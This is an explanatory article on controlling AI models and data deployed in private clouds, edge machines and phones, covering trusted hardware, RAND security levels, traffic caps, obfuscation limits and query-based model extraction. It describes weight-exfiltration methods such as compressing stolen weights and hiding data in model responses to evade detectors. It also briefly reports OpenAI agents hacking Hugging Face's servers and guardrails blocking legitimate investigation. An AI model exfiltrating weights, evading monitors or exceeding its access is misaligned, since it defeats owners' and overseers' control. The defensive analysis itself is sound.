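# Control over AI models and data deployed on private clouds, edge machines and client devices

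## What changes when a model leaves its owner's servers

Control over deployed AI models concerns what an organisation can still do about a model once it runs on machines that other people hold. The model owner is the organisation with the rights to the model. The operator is whoever runs the machine, which may be the owner, a customer, a cloud company or a phone user. An owner that is also the operator can decide who copies the model, watch how people use it, change it and switch it off. When someone else becomes the operator, the owner needs another basis for each of these powers, and no other basis exists for some of them.

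Until recently most customers chose between a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, which they reached through an account on the provider's servers, and an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run (Atlantic Council, *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, July 2026). A third arrangement is now spreading, in which a closed model runs in the customer's building but its owner still means to keep it secret. CIO Dive reported an early case, in which Google offered its Gemini models for use on customers' own premises. On 2 December 2026 Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* announced the same arrangement for Claude, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are coming too.

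### Weights, and what happens when a model answers

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. The weights are more valuable than the program. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which presents a design for private queries to cloud models, points out that the operations are largely standard and often public, while the learned weight matrices hold the provider's intellectual property. Anyone who has the weights and matching code can run a full copy of the model for as long as they like.

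A model's file is large but portable. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each and fit on a portable drive. A model with 120 billion weights needs about 60 gigabytes at the same precision, and the Atlantic Council counted more than thirty laptops due in autumn 2026 that could run one.

When a query arrives, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The processor passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, it multiplies them by matrices of weights, turning a list *x* into *Wx*, and performs some fixed operations in between. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. In the simplest set-up, a 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 passes, and on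 each pass the processor reads all or a large part of the weights from memory.

The multiplying circuits need the actual values in *W*. An operator can encrypt the file on disk and on the network, but the machine has to decrypt it before the first multiplication. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are very slow for large models. The weights remain exposed after decryption because a model in service stays in the graphics processor's memory persistently, according to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way of scrambling their layout there. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns that on a machine without special protection, an administrator with full privileges can inspect the memory and take out the weights or the customer's prompts.

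Location matters because it affects what kind of access people can get to a model. A customer of a hosted service has black-box access, meaning they can send queries and read answers. Someone who can read the memory of the machine running the model has white-box access to the weights and every intermediate value.

### Four places a model can run

*Model sovereignty is not about owning the model*, by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, treats control as a matter of who runs the computation and who can see, stop or change it. The table below compares four locations on these points and on physical access. A private cloud is computing infrastructure reserved for one organisation, in its own building or rented. An edge machine is a computer near the source of the data, such as a factory gateway, a vehicle or a clinic's server. A client device is the end user's own phone or laptop. The entries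 describe ordinary machines without special protection.

| Location | Who has physical access | Who is administrator | Who can see queries | Who can update or stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's hosted service | Owner, or the cloud company that rents it the machines | Owner | Owner | Owner, at any time |
| Customer's private cloud | Customer, or its data-centre landlord | Customer, or a contractor | Customer and the administrator | The administrator; the owner only through a link or key that it has kept |
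| Edge machine | Customer's staff on site, and sometimes strangers | Customer or an equipment supplier, often from a distance | Customer, and anyone who breaks into the machine | Customer; the owner at most while the machine is online |
| Client device | End user | End user, or an employer that manages the device | End user, and the app's maker if the app reports them | The app's or device's maker through updates, which a user can avoid by staying offline |

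The "owner's servers" in the top row are sometimes in another company's data centre. *CloakLM* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the providers that have given up physical control of the hardware by serving models this way. These providers still administer the servers and have a contract with the data centre company.

The private-cloud row varies most. Under the December announcement, Amazon's cloud company AWS installs and runs a system called an AI Factory in a room where the customer provides space and power. Amazon states that prompts and answers stay on machines in that room and that Anthropic has no access to them. Business Quarter adds that management still goes through the AWS region the installation belongs to. KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026), a German analysis of the offer, concludes that AWS and Anthropic decide which models run there, and notes that neither company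 describes operation without a network connection. In this on-premises arrangement, the customer has the building and the data, but AWS operates the system and Anthropic keeps its say over the model.

### Why customers want the model nearby

Data rules are the reason buyers most readily give for running models outside the owner's servers. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) quotes an executive vice-president of Akbank, a Turkish bank, as saying that local rules require banks to keep systems and data inside the country. Forlex, a Brazilian legal-technology company, cited law firms' confidentiality duties. The oil company Petrobras is less committed and is still exploring whether the service is feasible and worth the money. IDM's *On-Premise AI Stack Targets Regulated Industries* relays a survey in which 72% of IT leaders named data sovereignty and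 compliance as their top AI challenge, up from 49% a year earlier. Because the survey appears in coverage of a vendor's product launch, it is better evidence that concern is rising than of exactly how widespread it is.

TechTarget's *When to run AI on-premises vs. in the cloud* says that latency, the delay before an answer, matters where a model has to work beside factory equipment, and that workloads which run all day gain little from a cloud's ability to grow and shrink. Cost is harder to judge. NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors in question, promises relief from metered fees and more predictable bills. Thoughtworks cautions that the customer replaces a per-token price with a fixed cost, so the cost per token depends on usage, which the customer can influence but not easily forecast. The customer also has to ship new weights and keep versions consistent. Some machines, such as vehicles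 that lose signal, have to work without a connection and cannot rely on a hosted service.

### What there is to protect

Security engineers divide the subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a model, confidentiality means that nobody reads or copies the weights without the owner's permission. Integrity means that the weights and code that run are the ones the responsible party approved. Availability means that the model responds when people entitled to use it send a request. For data, confidentiality means that only authorised people read the prompts, files, answers and training records, integrity means that nobody changes them unnoticed, and availability means that those who need them can get them.

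*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks in much the same way, into availability violations, integrity violations and privacy compromises. For predictive models, it classes model extraction, in which an attacker works out a model's properties by querying it, as a privacy compromise. For generative models, it adds a category for misuse. This addition matters for deployed models because an operator can protect the weights from theft and still use them for a purpose the owner forbids.

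The interests of a model's owner and its customer conflict most directly over availability. The owner's ability to stop the model remotely is a safeguard for the owner but a single point of failure for a customer who depends on the model. KIberblick judges the AWS arrangement to be much better than a cloud service at keeping the customer's data from the provider, but says it leaves open whether the customer could carry on if the provider became unwilling or unable to supply the model.

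### Four means of enforcement

An owner has four ways to make a limit hold: physical custody, cryptography, trusted hardware and contract. Most real arrangements mix them.

Physical custody means keeping the machine that holds the model. It protects the weights well and needs no special design. *SpliTEE* (2026), a proposal for private queries to a hosted model, lists keeping the weights secret from users as a goal and notes that remote hosting readily achieves this, except against model stealing through prompts and answers. Custody does not prevent such stealing because customers must receive answers. Custody ends when someone else receives the machine or a readable copy of the weights.

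Cryptography protects the model file in transit and in storage. *CryptoTensors* (2025), for example, is an encrypted version of a common file format for weights. Someone who copies the file without a key cannot load it. The design relies on software alone, so an authorised user needs only an ordinary Python environment to decrypt the weights and run the model. This makes it easy to adopt, but it also means that the decrypted weights are in the memory of a machine the user administers, unprotected by the encryption.

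Trusted hardware is an attempt to close that gap. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data from being read or altered by the rest of the machine, including its administrator. Confidential computing means running whole workloads inside TEEs, and NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* lists the protection of weights on third-party machines among its main uses. Large models are harder to protect this way because they run mostly on accelerators rather than the central processor. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes two approaches: an accelerator with its own protection, or a bridge from a protected area of the central processor to the accelerator. *LLMs in Cloud* warns that large models outgrow the memory of conventional TEEs and slow down when data travels encrypted. *SpliTEE*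 assumes that nobody, including the service provider, can eavesdrop on a TEE, and calls this assumption standard, but it may not hold for a particular chip in a particular attacker's possession.

Attestation lets a remote party check what software a TEE has loaded. The hardware measures the software, typically by computing a short digest of each component, and signs a report of the measurements with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The remote party checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects. NVIDIA runs a service that compares a device's evidence with known-good values and returns a signed pass or fail. An owner can then send the decryption key only to a machine that passes, a step called key release. A pass shows that a genuine chip has loaded approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws or that nobody with physical access is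 probing the memory bus.

Contracts can cover what the other means of control cannot, such as the purpose for which a customer uses the model's answers. But a contract does not itself prevent a breach, so the owner has to discover one, identify who committed it and find a court that will act. For example, Western laboratories' terms of service forbid distillation, the training of a new model on a stronger one's answers. According to the Atlantic Council, Chinese laboratories that do it anyway face little effective enforcement, while Western builders who obey the terms fall behind.

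The AI Factory uses several of these at once. Anthropic gives up control of the building but leaves administration to AWS, with which it has a contract. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7, the new generation of AWS's protective hardware, was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. AWS says the hardware keeps even its own staff out of the workloads. KIberblick looked for an independent audit of that claim and found none, so for now customers can rely only on AWS's statement.

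### Microsoft's account of the edge

In September 2026 Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* described how responsibility shifts when the customer runs the machine. In a cloud service, separate companies own and vouch for the hardware, the platform and the weights. At the edge, the customer operates more of these layers and has to verify for itself that they can be trusted. The risks are also concentrated, because an attacker who tampers with the model, plants malicious firmware or slips hostile instructions into the model's input does so on the same machine that holds the model, the customer's data, the passwords and perhaps the controls of physical equipment.

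Microsoft proposes starting with two checks before anyone releases weights, keys or data to a machine. Attestation shows whether the machine and its running software are acceptable. Provenance, which is verifiable evidence of where a file came from and how it was produced, shows whether the model and its accompanying files are acceptable. Both checks are needed because an approved machine can load a poisoned model, and a compromised machine can run a sound one. Microsoft also wants each release to be a renewable lease that lapses when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state.

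This scheme is harder to apply to a machine without a connection. Such a machine receives no live threat detection, new policies or revocations, as Microsoft acknowledges, and has to verify and enforce everything locally. Microsoft advises running risky operations only where the hardware can protect the assets and supply acceptable evidence, and postponing them otherwise. The advice is sensible, but it is design guidance without test results. It is also meant mainly for a customer who wants to keep outsiders out. A model owner has to consider that the customer itself may copy the weights, and so cannot let the customer judge whether its own machine is fit to receive them. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* therefore assigns checking attestation and releasing keys to the model provider or a delegate it appoints.

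### Distrust in both directions

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes even a customer's private infrastructure as untrusted from the model owner's point of view. Customers also have reasons to distrust model owners. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council observes that OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, worries that buyers of closed models reveal business knowledge through their prompts and corrections, on top of the money they pay. For customers outside the United States, KIberblick points to the CLOUD Act, which can give US authorities access to data that a US company controls. Neither AWS's announcement nor Anthropic's addressed how far the act applies to an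 installation that AWS says it cannot read.

A proper security boundary, which separates the components a party must trust from those it assumes may be hostile, therefore has to protect both sides. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) gives a small example. The base model, with weights *W*₀, is public, but the adapter is secret. The adapter is a correction Δ*W* = (α/*r*)*BA*, where *B* and *A* are matrices of low rank *r* and α sets the correction's strength. The client must not be able to read the adapter or its key, and the adapter's owner must not be able to read the client's inputs, outputs or session keys. Both treat the cloud operator as a possible attacker who controls the host, the storage and the network. The client and the owner must still trust Intel's hardware isolation, the roots of its attestation and the software that both have approved. The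 design does not cover side channels (leaks through timing, power or memory traffic), denial of service, or copying of the model through its legitimate answers.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets similar limits for whole models. The enterprise never gets unencrypted weights or model keys, and the model provider gets no access to the enterprise's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs. An owner who accepts these terms can no longer directly see how people use the model, whereas on its own servers it could check queries for signs of misuse or systematic copying. The enterprise decides what anyone may log, and the owner learns only what the enterprise agrees to report.

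## Deciding which models and data may go where

An owner should decide what may leave its servers before paying for any protection, because the right protection depends on how much harm a loss would do and who could cause it. It should first list its assets, then identify who could attack each one at each location, describe the harm that copying it and altering it would each cause, and finally choose a location for each asset separately. For example, a company can send its model weights to a customer without sending its signing keys.

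A company that supplies software to hospitals might want to deploy two models. The larger one would run in a hospital's private cloud and draft discharge letters from patients' records. It has 70 billion weights at 8 bits (one byte) each, so its file is 70 GB. The smaller model, with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each, takes up 1.5 GB and would run in a phone app that answers patients' questions once they are home.

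### The assets, and what their loss would cost

The weights are the most expensive item on the list to produce, but several other items are easier to steal, and losing some of them would harm the hospital more.

| Asset | Harm from a copy | Harm from an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rival or a criminal runs the model without payment or limits | Wrong or hostile answers reach every ward at once |
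| Fine-tuned add-ons (small corrections trained for one task) | A rival gets the supplier's speciality, and perhaps traces of the letters used in training | The model behaves differently although the base file is intact |
| System prompts (standing instructions that precede each query) | An attacker learns which rules to get round | A rule disappears, such as one against suggesting doses |
| Safety filters (programs that screen questions and answers) | An attacker practises offline until something passes | Harmful answers get through, or useful ones vanish |
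| Retrieval index (a searchable store the model draws on) | Patients' records leak | The model relies on a false guideline |
| Keys | The thief opens whatever the key locks, or signs files in the supplier's name | The machine accepts an attacker's files, or shuts the hospital out |
| Logs | Queries about patients and staff leak | A theft leaves no trace |
| User data | Patients lose their confidentiality | A wrong record leads to a wrong treatment |

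In the example, the supplier owns the first four, the hospital owns the index, the logs and the user data, and each side holds keys. Know-how also belongs on the list, because the code that serves a model reveals part of how its makers built it. RAND, a US research institute, judges such insights harder to protect than weights because they are so widely spread.

The harm from a stolen copy of the weights depends on what the model can do when nobody supervises it. A thief also needs the model's architecture to run the weights, but RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, judges the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights. The thief can also remove the model's refusals. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes tests of several open-weight models in which removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra adds that information from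 a model is one small step towards a biological attack, and that nobody has a good way to test how much it helps with the other steps. If a supplier adapts a general model to write discharge letters, the general abilities are probably still there, so the supplier should assess those as well as the letters.

An altered model threatens the hospital more directly than the supplier, though the hospital may also alter the model on purpose. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a provider can no longer enforce its safeguards in every case when others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

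### Who could attack, and from where

On its own servers, the supplier has to worry about hackers, its own employees and the staff of any data centre it rents. In the hospital's private cloud, it must also worry about the hospital's administrators, their contractors, anyone who breaks into the hospital's network and anyone who obtains a discarded disk. Even an honest hospital can lose the model. RAND's collection of precedents includes the theft of 110 million customers' financial details from the retailer Target, whose attackers got into the network through its heating and ventilation system. On the phone, the supplier has to worry about everyone who installs the app, some of whom may install it only to extract the model.

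The risk of a leak depends on the number of copies as well as the care each customer takes. RAND warns that an attacker can steal weights from a less secure copy however well the owner guards the others. Suppose a supplier delivers a model to 40 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a leak in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Delivering to all 40 may therefore be a mistake even if the supplier could reasonably trust any one of them.

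### Writing the boundary down

The list of attackers becomes useful when both sides turn it into a written security boundary. NVIDIA does this for models that run under confidential computing. Its table lists seven parties, what the others trust each one to do, and what they must keep from it. The version below shortens the entries and adds who would fill each role at the hospital.

| Party | In the example | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
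|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The supplier | Defining the approved software, protecting the model | The hospital's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | The hospital's management | Deciding what data may enter and what anyone may log or keep | Unencrypted weights, model keys, model internals |
| Platform operator | The hospital's IT department | Availability, correct launch, approved operation | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
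| Confidential-computing software provider | A software vendor | Correct protection software, patches, enforcement of key release | The model keys in use, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | The maker of the letter-writing program | The program's behaviour, authorisation and logging, under the hospital's policy | Model keys, unencrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | The supplier or its delegate | Enforcing the release policy and auditing it | Administration of the machines, by default |
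| End user | Clinicians | Supplying permitted inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

NVIDIA separates the data owner from the platform operator, but the hospital is both. It therefore has to accept the prohibitions in both rows, and it cannot also be the key-release authority, because it would be judging its own machine. The supplier has a similar conflict if it also writes the letter-writing program, because that program handles unencrypted patient data and could log it. NVIDIA says its design does not prevent logging by the application, and suggests that the parties may still want a source code review or an outside audit of software that handles customers' data.

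The design also does not cover flawed model-serving code, a corrupt key-release administrator or physical attack. The omission of physical attack matters here because the hospital has the machine. The operator can also switch off the machine or block its network at any time. The design accepts this risk, so the table lists the operator as trusted for availability.

The entries depend on the underlying technology. In its version for Kubernetes, which distributes software across a group of machines, NVIDIA also trusts the platform operator to keep sensitive content out of the logs. Neither table has an entry for add-ons, system prompts or retrieval indexes. The supplier and the hospital would have to add these themselves and agree, for instance, on whether an add-on trained on the hospital's letters belongs to the hospital.

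### What RAND's security levels ask of a site

A boundary shows whom each party distrusts, but not how much effort to spend on keeping them out. The most widely used scale for protecting model weights comes from a 2024 RAND report, which defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 professional hackers who make a moderate effort. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, Level 4 most standard operations by leading state agencies, and Level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed widely on the top two. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined state.

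RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) turned the middle level into a framework of 262 controls, adapted from the NIST catalogue that US agencies use. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and an organisation should be able to introduce them in stages within six to twelve months. Level 3 is the natural target for the hospital model because it is the first level to cover insiders, and a customer's administrator has much the same access as an insider. The comparison is imperfect because an insider breaks rules set by the organisation that runs the site, and here the hospital sets those rules.

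This difference determines which controls still work after the move. The Level 3 measures in RAND's 2024 report fall into two groups. A supplier could require the first group by contract and send an auditor to check compliance. The hospital can put two locked or guarded entrances between any public space and the machines, and search for intruders about every hour and for unauthorised devices about every month. It can also patch critical flaws in production systems within seven days and admit outside testers. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* adds closed-circuit cameras, access logs kept for 90 days, and tracked custody and destruction of retired hardware.

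Even these measures need care. RAND wants the organisation itself or a high-end security firm to guard the data centre, rather than the building's owner, who here is the customer. The supplier also should not rely on a data-centre certificate that the hospital already has. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, finds that existing standards remain sound for ordinary computing but do not yet define model weights as critical data. They also lack a shared vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights.

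The second group presupposes that the owner runs the site:

- No third-party service has access to the weights.
- Authorised staff use the weights only through restricted interfaces, such as one that takes in text and returns text, and cannot read them directly. The exception is an isolated room from which no device may leave.
- At most 20 people can make copies, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.
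- The owner watches queries across all users for attempts to copy the model or defeat its safeguards.

All of these measures restrain the people who administer the machines or use the model, but at the hospital those people answer to the hospital, not the supplier. A contract can repeat the limit of 20, but the supplier would have to rely on the hospital's records to find out whether it had been exceeded. Trusted hardware could allow the restricted interface to run at the customer's site. The experts consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, but thought it was not yet ready for production. RAND placed confidential computing at Level 4.

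The phone model fails much earlier, at Level 2, which requires the owner to store weights only on servers. The 1.5 GB file on the phone cannot meet that requirement, however carefully the app is written.

### Why a traffic cap works only at home

One defence that owners use on their own servers is egress limiting, which caps how much data may leave a data centre. It depends on the weights being very large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a company that uses such limits.

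The hospital supplier's 70 GB file contains 70 × 10⁹ × 8 = 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits. A line that carries 1 gigabit per second moves them in 560 seconds, or about 9 minutes. If the supplier caps the line at 100 kilobits per second, the same file takes 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days, even if a thief has the whole line. Honest customers would barely notice the cap, because text takes up little data. At ten pages of 500 words per person per day, 100 kilobits per second is enough for roughly 36,000 people if they spread their use evenly over the day.

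Sixty-five days is an overestimate, though, because a thief can compress the file first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight and lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. Their method relies on the fact that a thief, unlike an operator, doesn't need the compressed model to run quickly and can repair it afterwards with some retraining. If the 70-billion-weight model could be compressed as heavily, it would shrink to about 10 GB, and a thief could copy it out in 9 days. It is uncertain whether it could, but their measurements on larger models suggest that larger models are easier to compress.

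Brown and colleagues also model the chance that a thief finishes before being noticed. If the defender has a fixed probability *p* of noticing the theft on any day, and the theft takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With *p* at 1%, a thief who needs 65 days succeeds 52% of the time, and one who needs 9 days succeeds 91% of the time.

Owners can respond with a tighter cap. For any interface that lets researchers run their own code, RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, and assuming that the weights' effective size is at most a tenth of the file size. Its experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and how much they hinder legitimate users. RAND also concedes that the approach may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous, since small models can be copied out quickly even at low data rates. At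 100 kilobits per second, the supplier's 1.5 GB phone model would take 33 hours.

A cap gives almost no protection to small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents an alarm that checks after every response whether a server is hiding data in its responses. Some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the 70 GB model would take about 19 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500, or seventeen 500-token responses. Keys should therefore stay off the machine that answers queries wherever the design allows.

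All of this assumes that the weights can leave only over the network. Brown and colleagues say explicitly that their attacker is not a physical insider and cannot copy the weights to a USB drive. The hospital's administrators are physical insiders. They can remove the disk and, if the file on it is encrypted, look for the decrypted weights in memory. They can also copy the model to another machine inside the hospital without using the external connection, and they configure the firewall that would enforce the cap. A cap at the hospital is still worth requesting because it may slow an outside hacker, but it would not stop the hospital itself. A cap doesn't help on the phone, because the user has already downloaded the file.

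### Choosing a location

The supplier has four options for each model, and it can combine them.

Keeping the model hosted preserves every control in RAND's second group, along with the traffic cap and the ability to see misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* credits Anthropic's closed system with helping the company discover that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Hosting can also provide security that no hospital will match. RAND's 2024 report called Level 5 impossible at the time, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built Level 5 sites that an owner could build today with proven technology. These sites must limit connectivity, keep their software fixed and restrict physical access, and RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency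 response. Hosting would also require patients' records to leave the hospital, so a hospital supplier can't use it if the hospital's rules forbid that.

Deploying a smaller model limits what a thief can gain. The supplier might train one that writes discharge letters well and does little else, and keep the 70-billion-parameter model on its own servers for difficult cases. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* outlines a stricter arrangement, in which a weaker model writes all the text and sends questions to a stronger one, whose answers are limited to a set number of bits. The paper proposes this as a way to tighten traffic caps, but a supplier could also use it to place only the weaker model with the customer. The questions would still leave the building, and in a hospital they may contain clinical details. The smaller model may also be worse at the job, so the supplier needs to test it on real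 letters before relying on this option.

Sending the full model under hardware protection is the only option that gives the hospital both the 70-billion-parameter model and custody of its records, and still tries to keep the weights secret. But NVIDIA says its design does not stop physical attacks or side channels, so the supplier should consider what would happen if someone extracted the weights. If the supplier would only lose some sales, hardware protection backed by a contract and regular audits is a reasonable risk. If a copy could cause serious harm no matter who held it, the supplier should keep the model on its own servers, even if that means losing the customer.

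The last option is to accept disclosure, which lets customers inspect and adapt the model and keep running it if the supplier fails. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights also strengthen defenders. For example, CBS News reported that after OpenAI agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the guardrails on leading closed models had blocked the work. But disclosure is irreversible, and few developers prepare for it properly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one satisfied all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most satisfied none.

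The supplier should assume that the model in the phone app will leak, whatever locks it later adds. It should test the 1.5 GB model with the safeguards removed, since a hostile user will run it that way. If the results are acceptable, the supplier can ship the app, but it should treat the model file as public from the first download and keep keys, confidential instructions and patient records out of it.

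## What encryption and software locks can do without trusted hardware

A supplier sending its 70-billion-weight model to a hospital will first encrypt the file, both at rest (on the disk) and in transit (over the network), usually with the cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES, but it works only on a version with some of the rounds removed and affects no production system. The key exchange is more vulnerable, because an eavesdropper can record it and the encrypted file today, then open both once a quantum computer can break the exchange. A supplier whose weights will still be valuable in ten years should deliver the key with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such computers. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers recommends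 hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and the highest security level each application can support.

All this protection ends when the model starts, because the key and the decrypted weights must then be on a machine that the hospital's administrator controls. The administrator can replace the decryption library with one that also writes its output to a second file, which is simpler than searching the memory and only has to work once to produce an unencrypted copy. The supplier can send the key late, keep it off the disk or split it into pieces, but the whole key must still be on the machine to decrypt the weights.

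### Licence checks and scrambled code

A licence check is code that lets a model run only if it finds a valid licence. An operator who can edit the program can make it run without one. The operator can also load the weights into other software, since most models use standard operations. The check still has some commercial use because it stops honest customers from accidentally using the model after their subscription ends. A stronger design puts the decryption key in the licence, so there is no check to remove. But once the key has been delivered, the operator can decrypt the weights and keep a copy, even if the key later expires.

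Code obfuscation rewrites a program to make it hard to understand, for example by adding useless instructions and tangling the order of execution. This slows attackers, sometimes enough to matter for a product with a short life. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, likens such methods to the Caesar cipher and notes that people regularly break them (Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*). Obfuscating the code also does little to protect a model's weights, because they are data and the processor still has to multiply by the weight matrices, which remain exposed unless the supplier masks them too.

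*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on models that run on users' devices. About half of the defences were meant to protect intellectual property, but only about a quarter of the attack papers dealt with threats to it.

### Why no obfuscator can hide everything

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first version 2001) proves that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box, which people can run without being able to see how it works. More precisely, anything that someone can efficiently compute from a virtual black box's code, they could also efficiently compute by only sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time and has to hide only a single bit.

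The proof uses two small programs built around two random secrets, α and β, each *k* bits long. The first program, *C*, returns β when its input is α and returns zeros otherwise. The second, *D*, takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 if not.

Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can feed *C* to *D* and get 1, which distinguishes *C* from a program that always returns zeros. Someone who can only send queries cannot make this distinction, because they have no code to feed in. With *k* = 128, a trillion guesses at α succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷. Guessing programs to give to *D* is no better, because a program passes only if it turns α into β. Barak and colleagues then join *C* and *D* into one program with a switch, so the result covers single programs too. Circuits need an extra construction, because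 a circuit accepts inputs of a fixed size and the scrambled *C* might be too big for *D*.

The theorem leaves open whether a particular language model can be hidden. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived and say that some useful class of programs might still be obfuscated. But restricting obfuscation to simple programs does not help much. Under widely believed assumptions, the result already holds for shallow circuits of threshold gates, which add up their inputs and switch on when the total passes a limit, much like the units of an early neural network. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) shows that even a quantum state cannot serve as a virtual black box for every ordinary circuit.

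### The weaker guarantee that survives

Barak and colleagues also suggested weaker goals, one of which, indistinguishability obfuscation, became a research field. It means that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts a result by Goldwasser and Rothblum that, for efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to the best obfuscation possible. So if any program of similar size could compute a model's function without revealing the model's weights, the obfuscated version would not reveal them either. The result does not establish whether such a program exists.

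For years, constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation rested on new assumptions, several of which other researchers broke. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction from four assumptions with a long history of study. Such obfuscation therefore very probably exists, but it is far too slow to use. Buterin puts the run time of such schemes above λ¹⁰, where λ is a security setting of about 100, or at least 10²⁰. A newer design called Diamond iO is much faster but relies on less tested assumptions, and Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, considers it still infeasible. These estimates are for programs far smaller than a language model.

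Even if obfuscation added no computing overhead, the hospital could still copy the obfuscated program and run it on ten machines because, as Buterin points out, an obfuscated program cannot prevent its own copying. Obfuscation might, however, stop the hospital from retraining the model, stripping out its refusals or removing a licence check built into the program. But the program cannot keep a reliable record of its earlier runs, so a licence that works on one copy would work on all of them.

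### Copying a model by asking it questions

Even a model whose weights are perfectly hidden reveals information about them through its answers. Barak and colleagues note that a function is trivial to obfuscate if it can be learned exactly from queries, because there is nothing left to hide. The protection an owner gets from hiding the weights therefore depends on how much an attacker can learn by querying the model.

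An attacker can learn everything about a small network by querying it. Many networks use units that output max(0, *w·x* + *b*), where *x* is the input and *w* and *b* are the unit's weights. Such a unit outputs zero until *w·x* + *b* becomes positive, and then its output rises in a straight line, so the network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. An attacker moves the input along a line, finds a kink and measures the slope on each side. For a unit in the first layer, the difference between the two slopes is proportional to *w*. After recovering that layer, the attacker moves on to the next. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered a digit-recognition network of 100,000 weights this way with about 3 million queries in under an hour. The worst error of their copy was 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million. The hardest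 remaining step was finding the signs of the units, which would have taken a search over 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for a network of 1.2 million weights. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, cut this to 30 minutes of computing.

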